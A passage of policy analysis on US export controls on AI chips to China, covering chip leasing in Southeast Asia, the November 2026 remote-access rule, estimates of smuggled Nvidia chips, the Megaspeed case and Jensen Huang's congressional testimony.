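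The gap also depends on American companies' progress, which controls could slow by shrinking their market. Lawfare argues that companies invest in research partly according to how much they can sell, so losing China weakens American chipmakers' incentive to innovate. Crosignani and colleagues estimated that revenue fell by 8.6% at American companies whose Chinese customers came under sanctions, but found no significant cut in those companies' investment. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 leading American and allied chip companies and found no substantial evidence of harm. Nvidia's revenue has doubled in the past year without most of its Chinese business, so it does not currently lack money for research.

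Huang's claim about the gap is more plausible as a prediction. A few years of protection could leave Huawei with better software and Chinese toolmakers with machines that no foreign government can withhold, and both would still help after the present shortages end. But Huawei can catch up only if Chinese companies improve faster than Nvidia and TSMC and develop their own replacement for the lithography machines that the United States and its allies still keep from them.

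## How Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia's best chips can rent Nvidia chips in another country, often in Southeast Asia, and train its models on them over a network instead of using Huawei's. Huang leaves this computing power out when he describes what Nvidia has lost.

Huang has separately defended Nvidia's sales to Southeast Asia. In Taipei in May 2025, he said flawed assumptions lay behind the AI Diffusion rule, which would have capped sales of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. His warning to House committees in December 2026 about ceding AI infrastructure leadership also concerned markets outside China. He presents such countries as places where American technology should win customers, but some of the chips their data centers buy serve Chinese companies.

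### How a lease works

A typical arrangement runs as follows:

1. A data center operator with no Chinese parent company orders Nvidia servers for a site in, for example, Malaysia. It may borrow much of the money.
2. A Chinese company signs a lease for the servers, which assures the lender that rent will come in to repay the loan.
3. The Chinese company's engineers log in over the network, copy their programs and training data to the site, and start training.
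4. When training ends, they copy the finished weights back to China, or leave the model on the rented servers to answer users.

The chips never enter China, and their distance from the engineers hardly matters. During training, the chips exchange huge amounts of data with one another, but that traffic stays inside the building. The engineers only have to send in the training data and retrieve the results. A training set of 15 trillion tokens takes up about 60 terabytes as plain text, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry in about 13 hours. The same connection can return a finished model with 700 billion one-byte weights in less than ten minutes.

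Chinese companies could also use the rented chips to run models for users in China, since a signal takes only about 26 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back through optical fiber. But Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so the rented chips are better suited to training and to serving customers outside China. This fits how Chinese companies already divide their work, with more of the inference going to domestic chips.

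### Why companies rented instead of buying

American export law regulates the movement of goods, software and technology. In January 2009, BIS advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Malaysian operator could therefore let a Chinese customer use an H100 that Nvidia could not have shipped to the customer in China.

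Chinese companies had much less freedom to buy chips for their own data centers abroad. The 2023 licence requirement applies to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but did not apply to an independent Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant.

The Trump administration's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule created some doubt about this, because the rule had rewritten parts of the older controls and it was unclear which parts still applied. BIS settled the question on 31 May 2026, according to a legal note, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). In its guidance, BIS (2026) said the requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the Diffusion rule and remained in force. It also said that genuine data center operators who were otherwise following the rules did not have to stop their existing activities.

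Most people in the industry therefore had good reason to think leasing was legal. BIS has since taken a stricter view of some earlier deals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from another law firm, calls BIS's current claims about their legal status "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the old opinions could still face questions about whether it knew, when it bought the chips, that they were really for a Chinese company.

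### ByteDance in Malaysia

ByteDance has been expanding in Malaysia for years. In June 2024 the country's trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said the company planned to invest about 10 billion ringgit (then about $2.1 billion) in an AI hub there, including 1.5 billion ringgit to expand data center facilities in the state of Johor.

Operators can borrow to finance such leases. In a more recent deal, bankers were arranging a $480 million loan before November 2026 to pay for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, Kok and colleagues report. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $40,000 per B300, the loan would buy 12,000 chips, equivalent to about 27,600 H100s. That is nearly 3% of the computing power Chinese companies are thought to have abroad. The true number could be lower, since servers and networking also cost money, or higher if the operator put in its own money.

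The lender's risk depends mostly on whether ByteDance stays. If the operator repays the loan over four years at 8% interest, it owes about $145 million a year. To cover that, it has to earn $1.38 an hour from every chip, day and night, before paying for electricity or the building. If ByteDance had to leave after one year, the operator would still owe about $370 million on chips that lose value with each new Nvidia generation. Another tenant might take them, but probably not on the same terms.

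A legal change can stop a project before any official refuses a licence. The bankers paused work on this loan after Washington announced its new rule.

### How much computing power is abroad

Kok and colleagues report that, before the new rule, the Institute for Progress expected the computing power Chinese companies can use abroad to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million at the end of 2027. Both the institute's starting figure and the 30% share given by Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research are estimates, and they may define access differently.

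The projected increase of 1.8 million H100-equivalents is about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2026. Renting was on course to become a larger part of China's AI industry, rather than a temporary measure until Huawei caught up.

If Wang and the Institute for Progress are both right, Chinese companies have about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at home. For the overseas share to stay at 30% in 2027, they would have to add another 4.2 million at home in one year, nearly five times what Huawei made in 2026. The table compares three outcomes for the end of 2027 if they add only 2 million at home.

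| Outcome | At home (millions of H100-equivalents) | Abroad | Total | Total compared with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 4.3 | 2.8 | 7.1 | |
| The rule stops growth abroad | 4.3 | 1.0 | 5.3 | −25% |
| The rule ends renting abroad | 4.3 | 0 | 4.3 | −39% |

Even if existing leases survived, Chinese companies would lose a quarter of the computing power they could have expected. To replace it, Chinese chipmakers would have to add almost twice as much computing power in 2027 as the table assumes, which is unlikely because high-bandwidth memory is in short supply.

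### The rule of November 2026

Rumors of a rule had circulated for some time. On 11 November, Garekar (2026) reported in *Data centres in S-E Asia could be the first to feel heat* that American analysts expected tighter limits on Southeast Asian data centers that rent to Chinese companies. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that publishing the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

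BIS announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which means it is in force but BIS can still revise it after public comments, due by 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

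The rule regulates the rental service indirectly, by controlling the chips. According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports advanced chips, or later passes them on, needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data center that will give Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. American export law treats awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking how the chips will be used. Regulating the chips lets BIS act under its existing authority over goods while the Remote Access Security Act is pending in the Senate.

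The requirement covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China. It applies to data centers in any foreign country, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by moving from Malaysia to Japan or the Gulf.

"Significant" means a combined total processing performance of more than 12 million across all the chips involved. BIS has used the same measure since 2023 to decide which individual chips need a licence. The table shows how few chips it takes to reach 12 million.

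| Hardware | Total processing performance | Number needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 chips |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 330 chips |
| GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips | about 2.9 million | just over 4 racks |

The threshold is fixed, so it will become more restrictive as chips improve. A single rack of Nvidia's new Rubin chips already uses up at least four-fifths of it.

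A Chinese company that rents an installation just below the threshold could still train smaller models and run experiments, but it could not train models that compete with the best American ones. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 with about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed. The same job would take about five months on 760 H100s. But the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year, by McGuire's figures. If DeepSeek's needs grew at that pace for two years, its next run would take more than seven years on the same 760 chips.

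It also can't simply spread a large job over many small sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that are linked, which means they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. Training across several sites would normally link them, and running one chatbot from several sites might too if the operator shifts users between them.

### Licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil

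A second requirement depends on the country instead of the customer. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries. Chips for companies that are based in America or have an American parent are exempt as long as suppliers file reports, which Stan says are monthly.

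The two requirements overlap, as these examples show.

| Recipient of the chips | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia | Yes, as since 2023 |
| A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, with regular reports |
| An American cloud company in Malaysia that rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies | Yes, because of the customers |
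| A Japanese operator in Japan that rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies | Yes, because of the customers |
| A Japanese operator in Japan that rents them less than the threshold | No |

The exemption for American companies gives Microsoft or Amazon an advantage over a local operator even when neither has Chinese customers. That fits Washington's aim of spreading American technology, but it also gives Southeast Asian governments a reason to see the rule as protectionist.

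BIS made an exception to the limits on Chinese customers for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exception matters a great deal to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on a recommender system. But the same Blackwell chips that rank videos can also train language models, so an operator relying on the exception needs a way to know what its customer is using them for.

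The rule also covers chips already in place. If an operator bought chips for local customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence. Operators that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

If an operator's chips are already running, that threat deters it mainly because it hopes to buy more chips later. Some operators might be tempted to keep a profitable Chinese tenant and give up on expanding. But they would also risk losing repairs and spare parts, and BIS could put them on the Entity List.

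BIS will review applications to serve Chinese companies case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the rule is not a ban, although many headlines called it one. Washington has approved large sales to the same companies under a case-by-case policy before. It had licensed Tencent and its subsidiaries to buy 150,000 AI chips for use in China, yet an operator in Malaysia now needs a licence to rent them about 760 H200s. The licence requirement makes more sense for Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies could rent abroad even though Washington has never licensed their sale to China.

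### The first weeks under the rule

Suppliers reacted at once. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Those are four of the five countries that now require a licence, so it is unsurprising that suppliers would pause while they work out whom they can serve. But five days before the rule, Garekar reported that Nvidia was tightening its own procedures after the revelations about Huang, so the rule may not be the only cause.

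On 18 November Tencent told investors that reduced access to advanced computing power could slow development of a future generation of its Hunyuan model. Its president, Martin Lau, said on the earnings call, "It sets everyone back in China." The next day Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company could scale back its long-term target for data center expansion.

Executives have an incentive to blame a foreign government for delays they might have had anyway. Still, Wu's statement is some evidence that Alibaba can't fully replace the rented chips with Huawei's Ascends or its own T-Head chips. If it could, it would have less reason to reduce its plans. Ho expects the development and release of Chinese models to slow significantly, and to slow further in the coming months.

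So far the rule has mostly affected plans. Until mid-February, Chinese companies can keep using capacity they already rent, and Reuters reported on 12 November that they had been scrambling to secure more. The rule may have little effect on the models they release in early 2027, because much of the training will have taken place on chips rented under the old rules.

Beijing threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, but it has little direct control over the leases. Chinese officials can't make a Malaysian operator risk its supply of Nvidia chips. They can retaliate in other ways, such as by restricting mineral exports, or raise the matter in talks, where BIS's case-by-case policy gives Washington room to make concessions.

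The host governments have more to lose. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists possible penalties, including import restrictions and a lower status in the American export control system. Malaysia tried to satisfy Washington in July 2025 by requiring a permit for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips. Malaysia can use this requirement to intercept chips on their way to China, but leased chips never leave the country. Under the new rule, Washington also wants to know who is using them.

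Governments in the region therefore have to weigh Chinese tenants against access to American chips and markets. Losing ByteDance would hurt Malaysia less than losing Nvidia, so it has a strong incentive to comply with Washington's rules. It may also want a second supplier in case those rules change again. Huawei's plan to rent out Ascend clusters abroad from 30 November would give customers that option, though Huawei has few chips to spare.

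### What renting means for Huang's claim

Nvidia earned money whenever an operator bought its chips to lease to a Chinese tenant. If the one million H100-equivalents abroad were all B300s at $40,000 each, they would have cost about $17 billion. This is only a rough estimate, because the actual mix includes older chips and some of the money went to server makers. But it is several times the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026.

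The projected growth of 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027 would have been worth more, about $31 billion at the same price. That is more than half of the $50 billion at which Huang valued China's whole AI chip market in 2025. Nvidia would also have kept the 25% that Washington takes from H200 sales. "Conceded" describes Nvidia's position inside China reasonably well, but the company was still pursuing Chinese demand abroad, where it had little competition.

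Renting also kept developers on CUDA, even at companies that were installing Ascend chips in China. The most demanding training is also the hardest to move to CANN, so the developers Huang most wants to keep were probably among the most likely to use rented Nvidia chips.

This weakens Huang's claim that the controls forced Chinese developers onto Chinese hardware, because for much of the time they were in force, the leading companies had a legal way to avoid it. But his warning now applies more strongly. If Washington refuses most of the new licences, Chinese companies will lose their main legal access to Blackwell chips and will have to use Huawei's Ascend chips for training they have so far avoided doing on them. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have already begun moving part of their budgets.

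Supporters of the controls argue that if Chinese companies got nearly a third of their computing power from Nvidia chips abroad, they had never faced a complete set of controls, so the strength of their models is poor evidence that controls don't work. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

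Supporters who use that defense when Chinese models do well can't also credit the controls with most of America's lead. Some of that lead must come from other advantages, since Chinese companies could rent the same chips as their American competitors, though fewer and probably at higher prices.

Renting was a loophole if the controls are meant to minimize China's computing power, but a sensible compromise if they are meant to keep that power where Washington can restrict it. Washington has now shown that it can put access to the equivalent of a million H100s at risk with 90 days' notice.

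But each use of that power makes it less valuable. A Chinese company that loses a lease in February will be reluctant to build its next model around another lease, even if BIS later offers licences freely. It would want chips that nobody abroad can switch off, and for most Chinese companies that means waiting for Huawei or finding Nvidia chips already smuggled into China.

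## Chips diverted to China and Huang's testimony to Congress

Some Chinese companies already run Nvidia chips that US rules bar from China, and nobody has a reliable count of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that they use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That would probably give China more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that on 3 December Huang publicly acknowledged for the first time that smugglers take Nvidia's chips to China, which he had long denied.

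Diversion is possible because Nvidia rarely deals with the final user. It sells chips to server makers, which sell the servers to data centers and cloud companies, sometimes through resellers. Any buyer along the way can misstate where the servers are going.

### What 1.5 gigawatts means

Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, say that many more Nvidia chips leave the countries that make them than turn up in data centers outside China. The difference can also include chips in warehouses, or in data centers whose owners don't report them. SemiAnalysis also relies partly on private sources, so outsiders can't fully check its total.

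The table converts 1.5 gigawatts into chips. The lower figures assume that cooling and other building equipment take a fifth of the power.

| If all the chips were | Power per chip | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s or H200s | about 1.3 kW | 920,000–1.2 million | 0.9–1.2 million |
| B200s (Blackwell) | about 2.0 kW | 600,000–750,000 | 1.4–1.7 million |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, slightly below this range. But the diverted chips may have arrived over several years. The total would also overstate smuggling if it includes H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023.

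SemiAnalysis's estimate is hard to reconcile with those of Hutong Research and the Institute for Progress, which together imply that Chinese companies have about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at home. Huawei's output for 2025 and 2026 would account for up to 1.45 million of those. The remaining 850,000 or so would have to include chips from every other Chinese chipmaker and all the Nvidia chips in the country, legal or not. Either SemiAnalysis's figure is too high, or Chinese companies have more computing power at home than the other estimates imply.

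### What trade records show

Nanos and colleagues report that China's customs data show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's data do. Most of that gap could arise without smuggling, because China records where servers were made and Taiwan records where they were shipped. If a Taiwanese factory ships $100 million worth of servers to Malaysia and a reseller sends them on to China, Taiwan correctly records an export to Malaysia and China correctly records an import from Taiwan. The figures also differ because goods spend weeks in transit and import values often include freight and insurance.

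The customs category also covers ordinary servers, which need no licence, so the gap shows that many servers reach China indirectly but not what is inside them.

The prices are better evidence. The Malaysian and Indonesian trade averages $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which is far too much for an ordinary server but about right for one with eight advanced AI chips. The average jumped in 2026 and is now higher than the average for servers going to the United States, where companies buy enormous numbers of AI servers. SemiAnalysis uses such data to identify at least about $11 billion of trade in 2026.

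Some of this trade may be legal. If 50,000 licensed H200s entered China in eight-chip servers priced at $400,000 per server, they would account for $2.5 billion. But Washington's license terms favored shipments from the United States, so licensed H200s don't easily explain expensive servers coming through Malaysia.

At $400,000 per server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with 220,000 chips. Those chips would use 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts, about a quarter of SemiAnalysis's total. The rest of the total must include chips that arrived in earlier years or by routes missing from the trade data, or be based on data that SemiAnalysis has not published. Nanos and colleagues call the public statistics "infallible", which is too strong for an inference from average prices.

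The 220,000 chips could also help explain why IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia reported very few sales there. But even if all 220,000 had arrived by June, they would make up only about a third of IDC's count.

### Chinese projects that specify restricted chips

Reuters looked for the chips in Chinese paperwork. Its reporters examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, construction contracts and company disclosures, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). They found projects worth more than 23 billion yuan (over $3 billion) that were designed around H100, H200 or H800 chips. (The $3.9 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

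The $3 billion total combines planned investments and signed contracts with finished installations. One data center in Gansu province expected thousands of Nvidia chips before the end of the year, but Reuters could not establish whether they had arrived. The total also includes buildings and power systems. Even if the developers spent all of it on servers at $400,000 each, they would get only about 60,000 chips.

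Some of the projects already use restricted chips, though the documents don't show how the projects got them. An H800 may have been legal when its owner bought it, and since January 2026 an H200 could have been imported under licence.

The buyers of Nvidia's chips in the review include universities, regional computing centers and ventures backed by local governments, even though Beijing has been steering state-funded data centers toward domestic chips. If local officials are still planning to use Nvidia's chips, they either doubt they can get enough of Huawei's Ascend chips or don't want to rewrite their software.

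### Prosecutions

Criminal cases give firmer evidence, but about much smaller quantities. On 8 December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Prosecutors said the company, its owner and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. On the same day, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. A few weeks earlier, prosecutors in Florida had charged four people over exports to China that included 400 older A100s.

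A guilty plea establishes the facts of one case, but prosecutions cover only the smugglers whom investigators catch. The $160 million is about 1.5% of the trade that SemiAnalysis identified for 2026 alone. The Texas case does fit another of the firm's conclusions, that re-export from the United States is the largest source of diverted chips.

### Megaspeed

The biggest current investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed began as a little-known offshoot of a Chinese gaming company and grew rapidly in 2023, the year Alice Huang took control. Citing Bloomberg, he said it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to the edited transcript in Decoding Fox News' *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate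 Committee on Banking* (2026). That figure matches Nvidia's H20 sales to all of China in the quarter when Washington blocked the chip.

US officials believe Megaspeed's chips went on to China. In late November, Bloomberg linked the company to a data center campus in China that reportedly holds smuggled Nvidia chips, at least some of them owned by a company that Alice Huang controls (Deutscher, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*). The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into possible export violations involving Megaspeed. The Commerce Department has blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, three with Megaspeed in their names, according to *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Reuters found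 no link between Megaspeed and the projects it reviewed.

Huang told senators that he learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers, and put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, NPR reports. The New York Times reported that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million in chips after that. Selling to a company on its own no-sell list would not necessarily have broken the law, but it would make Nvidia's internal checks look weak.

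### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 12 November over his affair with Alice Huang, a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or US national security had been compromised.

The board reinstated Huang on 23 November after President Trump and Vice President JD Vance urged it to, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). In a CNBC interview reposted as *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026), Trump said a "very thorough investigation" had shown that Huang used bad judgment but "did nothing wrong". The Justice Department's investigation involving Megaspeed was still open in December.

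Jensen Huang still does not believe that Alice Huang is a Chinese intelligence asset, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026), and China denies that she was involved in espionage. He says he never gave her confidential information and the US government never warned him about her. He also says their relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026. If so, it began after Megaspeed had become a major buyer, which supports his statement that Nvidia's sales staff managed the account. But the relationship would also have been going on when Nvidia put Megaspeed on the list and during any sales that followed.

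### What Huang told Congress

Two House committees questioned Huang in private on 1 December. He was under oath, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in more than 250 pages of transcript, and the two Republican chairmen accused him of "willful blindness".

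Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Huang had agreed in the interview that "some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". In March 2025 Huang had reportedly told Congress that there was no evidence of this. By then he knew that the government was investigating Megaspeed, which should have made him more cautious, even though an investigation is not proof of diversion.

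His opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December differed from the one he had given the House two days earlier. Hanson compared them:

| Subject | House, 1 December | Senate, 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | It "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge" | "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China" |
| Compliance | He believed Nvidia had obeyed all export control laws | Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully" |
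| Smuggling | Nvidia had not sold to anyone it believed was diverting chips | The same, but "no company alone can stop smuggling" |
| China | Restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market | No mention of Huawei |

The Senate version of the sentence about Megaspeed describes only what Huang believed, so it would remain true even if investigators proved that the company had diverted chips. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that, under questioning, he still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls.

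NPR reports that Huang told the senators he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. He did not accept that Megaspeed was responsible. In October he had said that Nvidia had counted all of Megaspeed's GPUs. He told Van Hollen that Nvidia's staff had visited Megaspeed's sites, compared the chips there with the ones Nvidia had shipped, and found no evidence of diversion. But he also said that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's affiliates "through media reports, just as you are".

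That is a serious gap because a count at known sites can show that the chips were there on the day of the visit, but not where they went afterward or whether other chips went to an affiliate Nvidia didn't know about.

Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about smuggling and said that Nvidia had sold "nearly a million advanced chips to China", as Decoding Fox News quotes her. She seems to have meant the 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved for sale, most of which had not reached Chinese customers. As of mid-November, there had been no public finding that Huang had broken export control laws, according to AsiaOne. Congress is still investigating, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December.

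Huang's Senate statement discusses selling to China without repeating his warnings about 5G and Huawei's protected market. He wrote instead that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". He kept his broader principle that the world should build its AI on American technology, so he has probably not changed his mind about the controls. But senators wanted to know why Nvidia's chips were still arriving in China, so it would have been awkward to tell them that American rules had driven the company out.

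### What diversion means for the argument over the controls

Smuggling is strong evidence that Chinese buyers still want Nvidia's chips. In October, sellers in mainland China were asking about $890,000 for a server with eight H200s, roughly twice the average value in the trade data. Buyers who pay that much and accept the risk of having no warranty or spare parts evidently think they need Nvidia's chips. This counts against Huang's statement that China has all the chips it needs.

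Diversion also changes what "conceded" means, because Nvidia gave up its direct sales in China but was still paid by the first buyers of chips that ended up there. The $11 billion that SemiAnalysis identified is more than four times the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China under licence in the quarter to October 2026, though part of the $11 billion went to server makers and resellers. Developers who use diverted chips also stay on CUDA, as do those who rent Nvidia chips abroad, so Huawei has gained fewer developers than Nvidia's sales figures suggest.

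Supporters of the controls have to accept that a lot of computing power has probably reached China despite them. But the controls still have some effect. If smuggling doubles the price, a Chinese company gets half as many chips for its money. Even the highest figure in the conversion table, 1.7 million H100-equivalents, is about 7% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

Licences for the H200 were available from January 2026, yet SemiAnalysis sees the sharpest signs of diversion in that year. Beijing was holding back most of the licensed chips, so buyers still had a reason to use smugglers. People who favor sales could argue that licensed chips are better than smuggled ones, since Washington would at least know who had them and collect its 25%, but the experience of 2026 gives this argument little support.

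If SemiAnalysis has read the customs data correctly, Chinese officials recorded imports of billions of dollars' worth of restricted servers while about 600,000 licensed H200s waited in Hong Kong. The officials may not have checked what was in the servers, or Beijing may have preferred chips that came without American conditions on who could use them. The second explanation would fit the view that Beijing is rationing Nvidia's chips rather than rejecting them.

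The November rule on data centers abroad will do little about chips that leave from the United States. The location tracking in the Chip Security Act could help with those if smugglers can't disable it.
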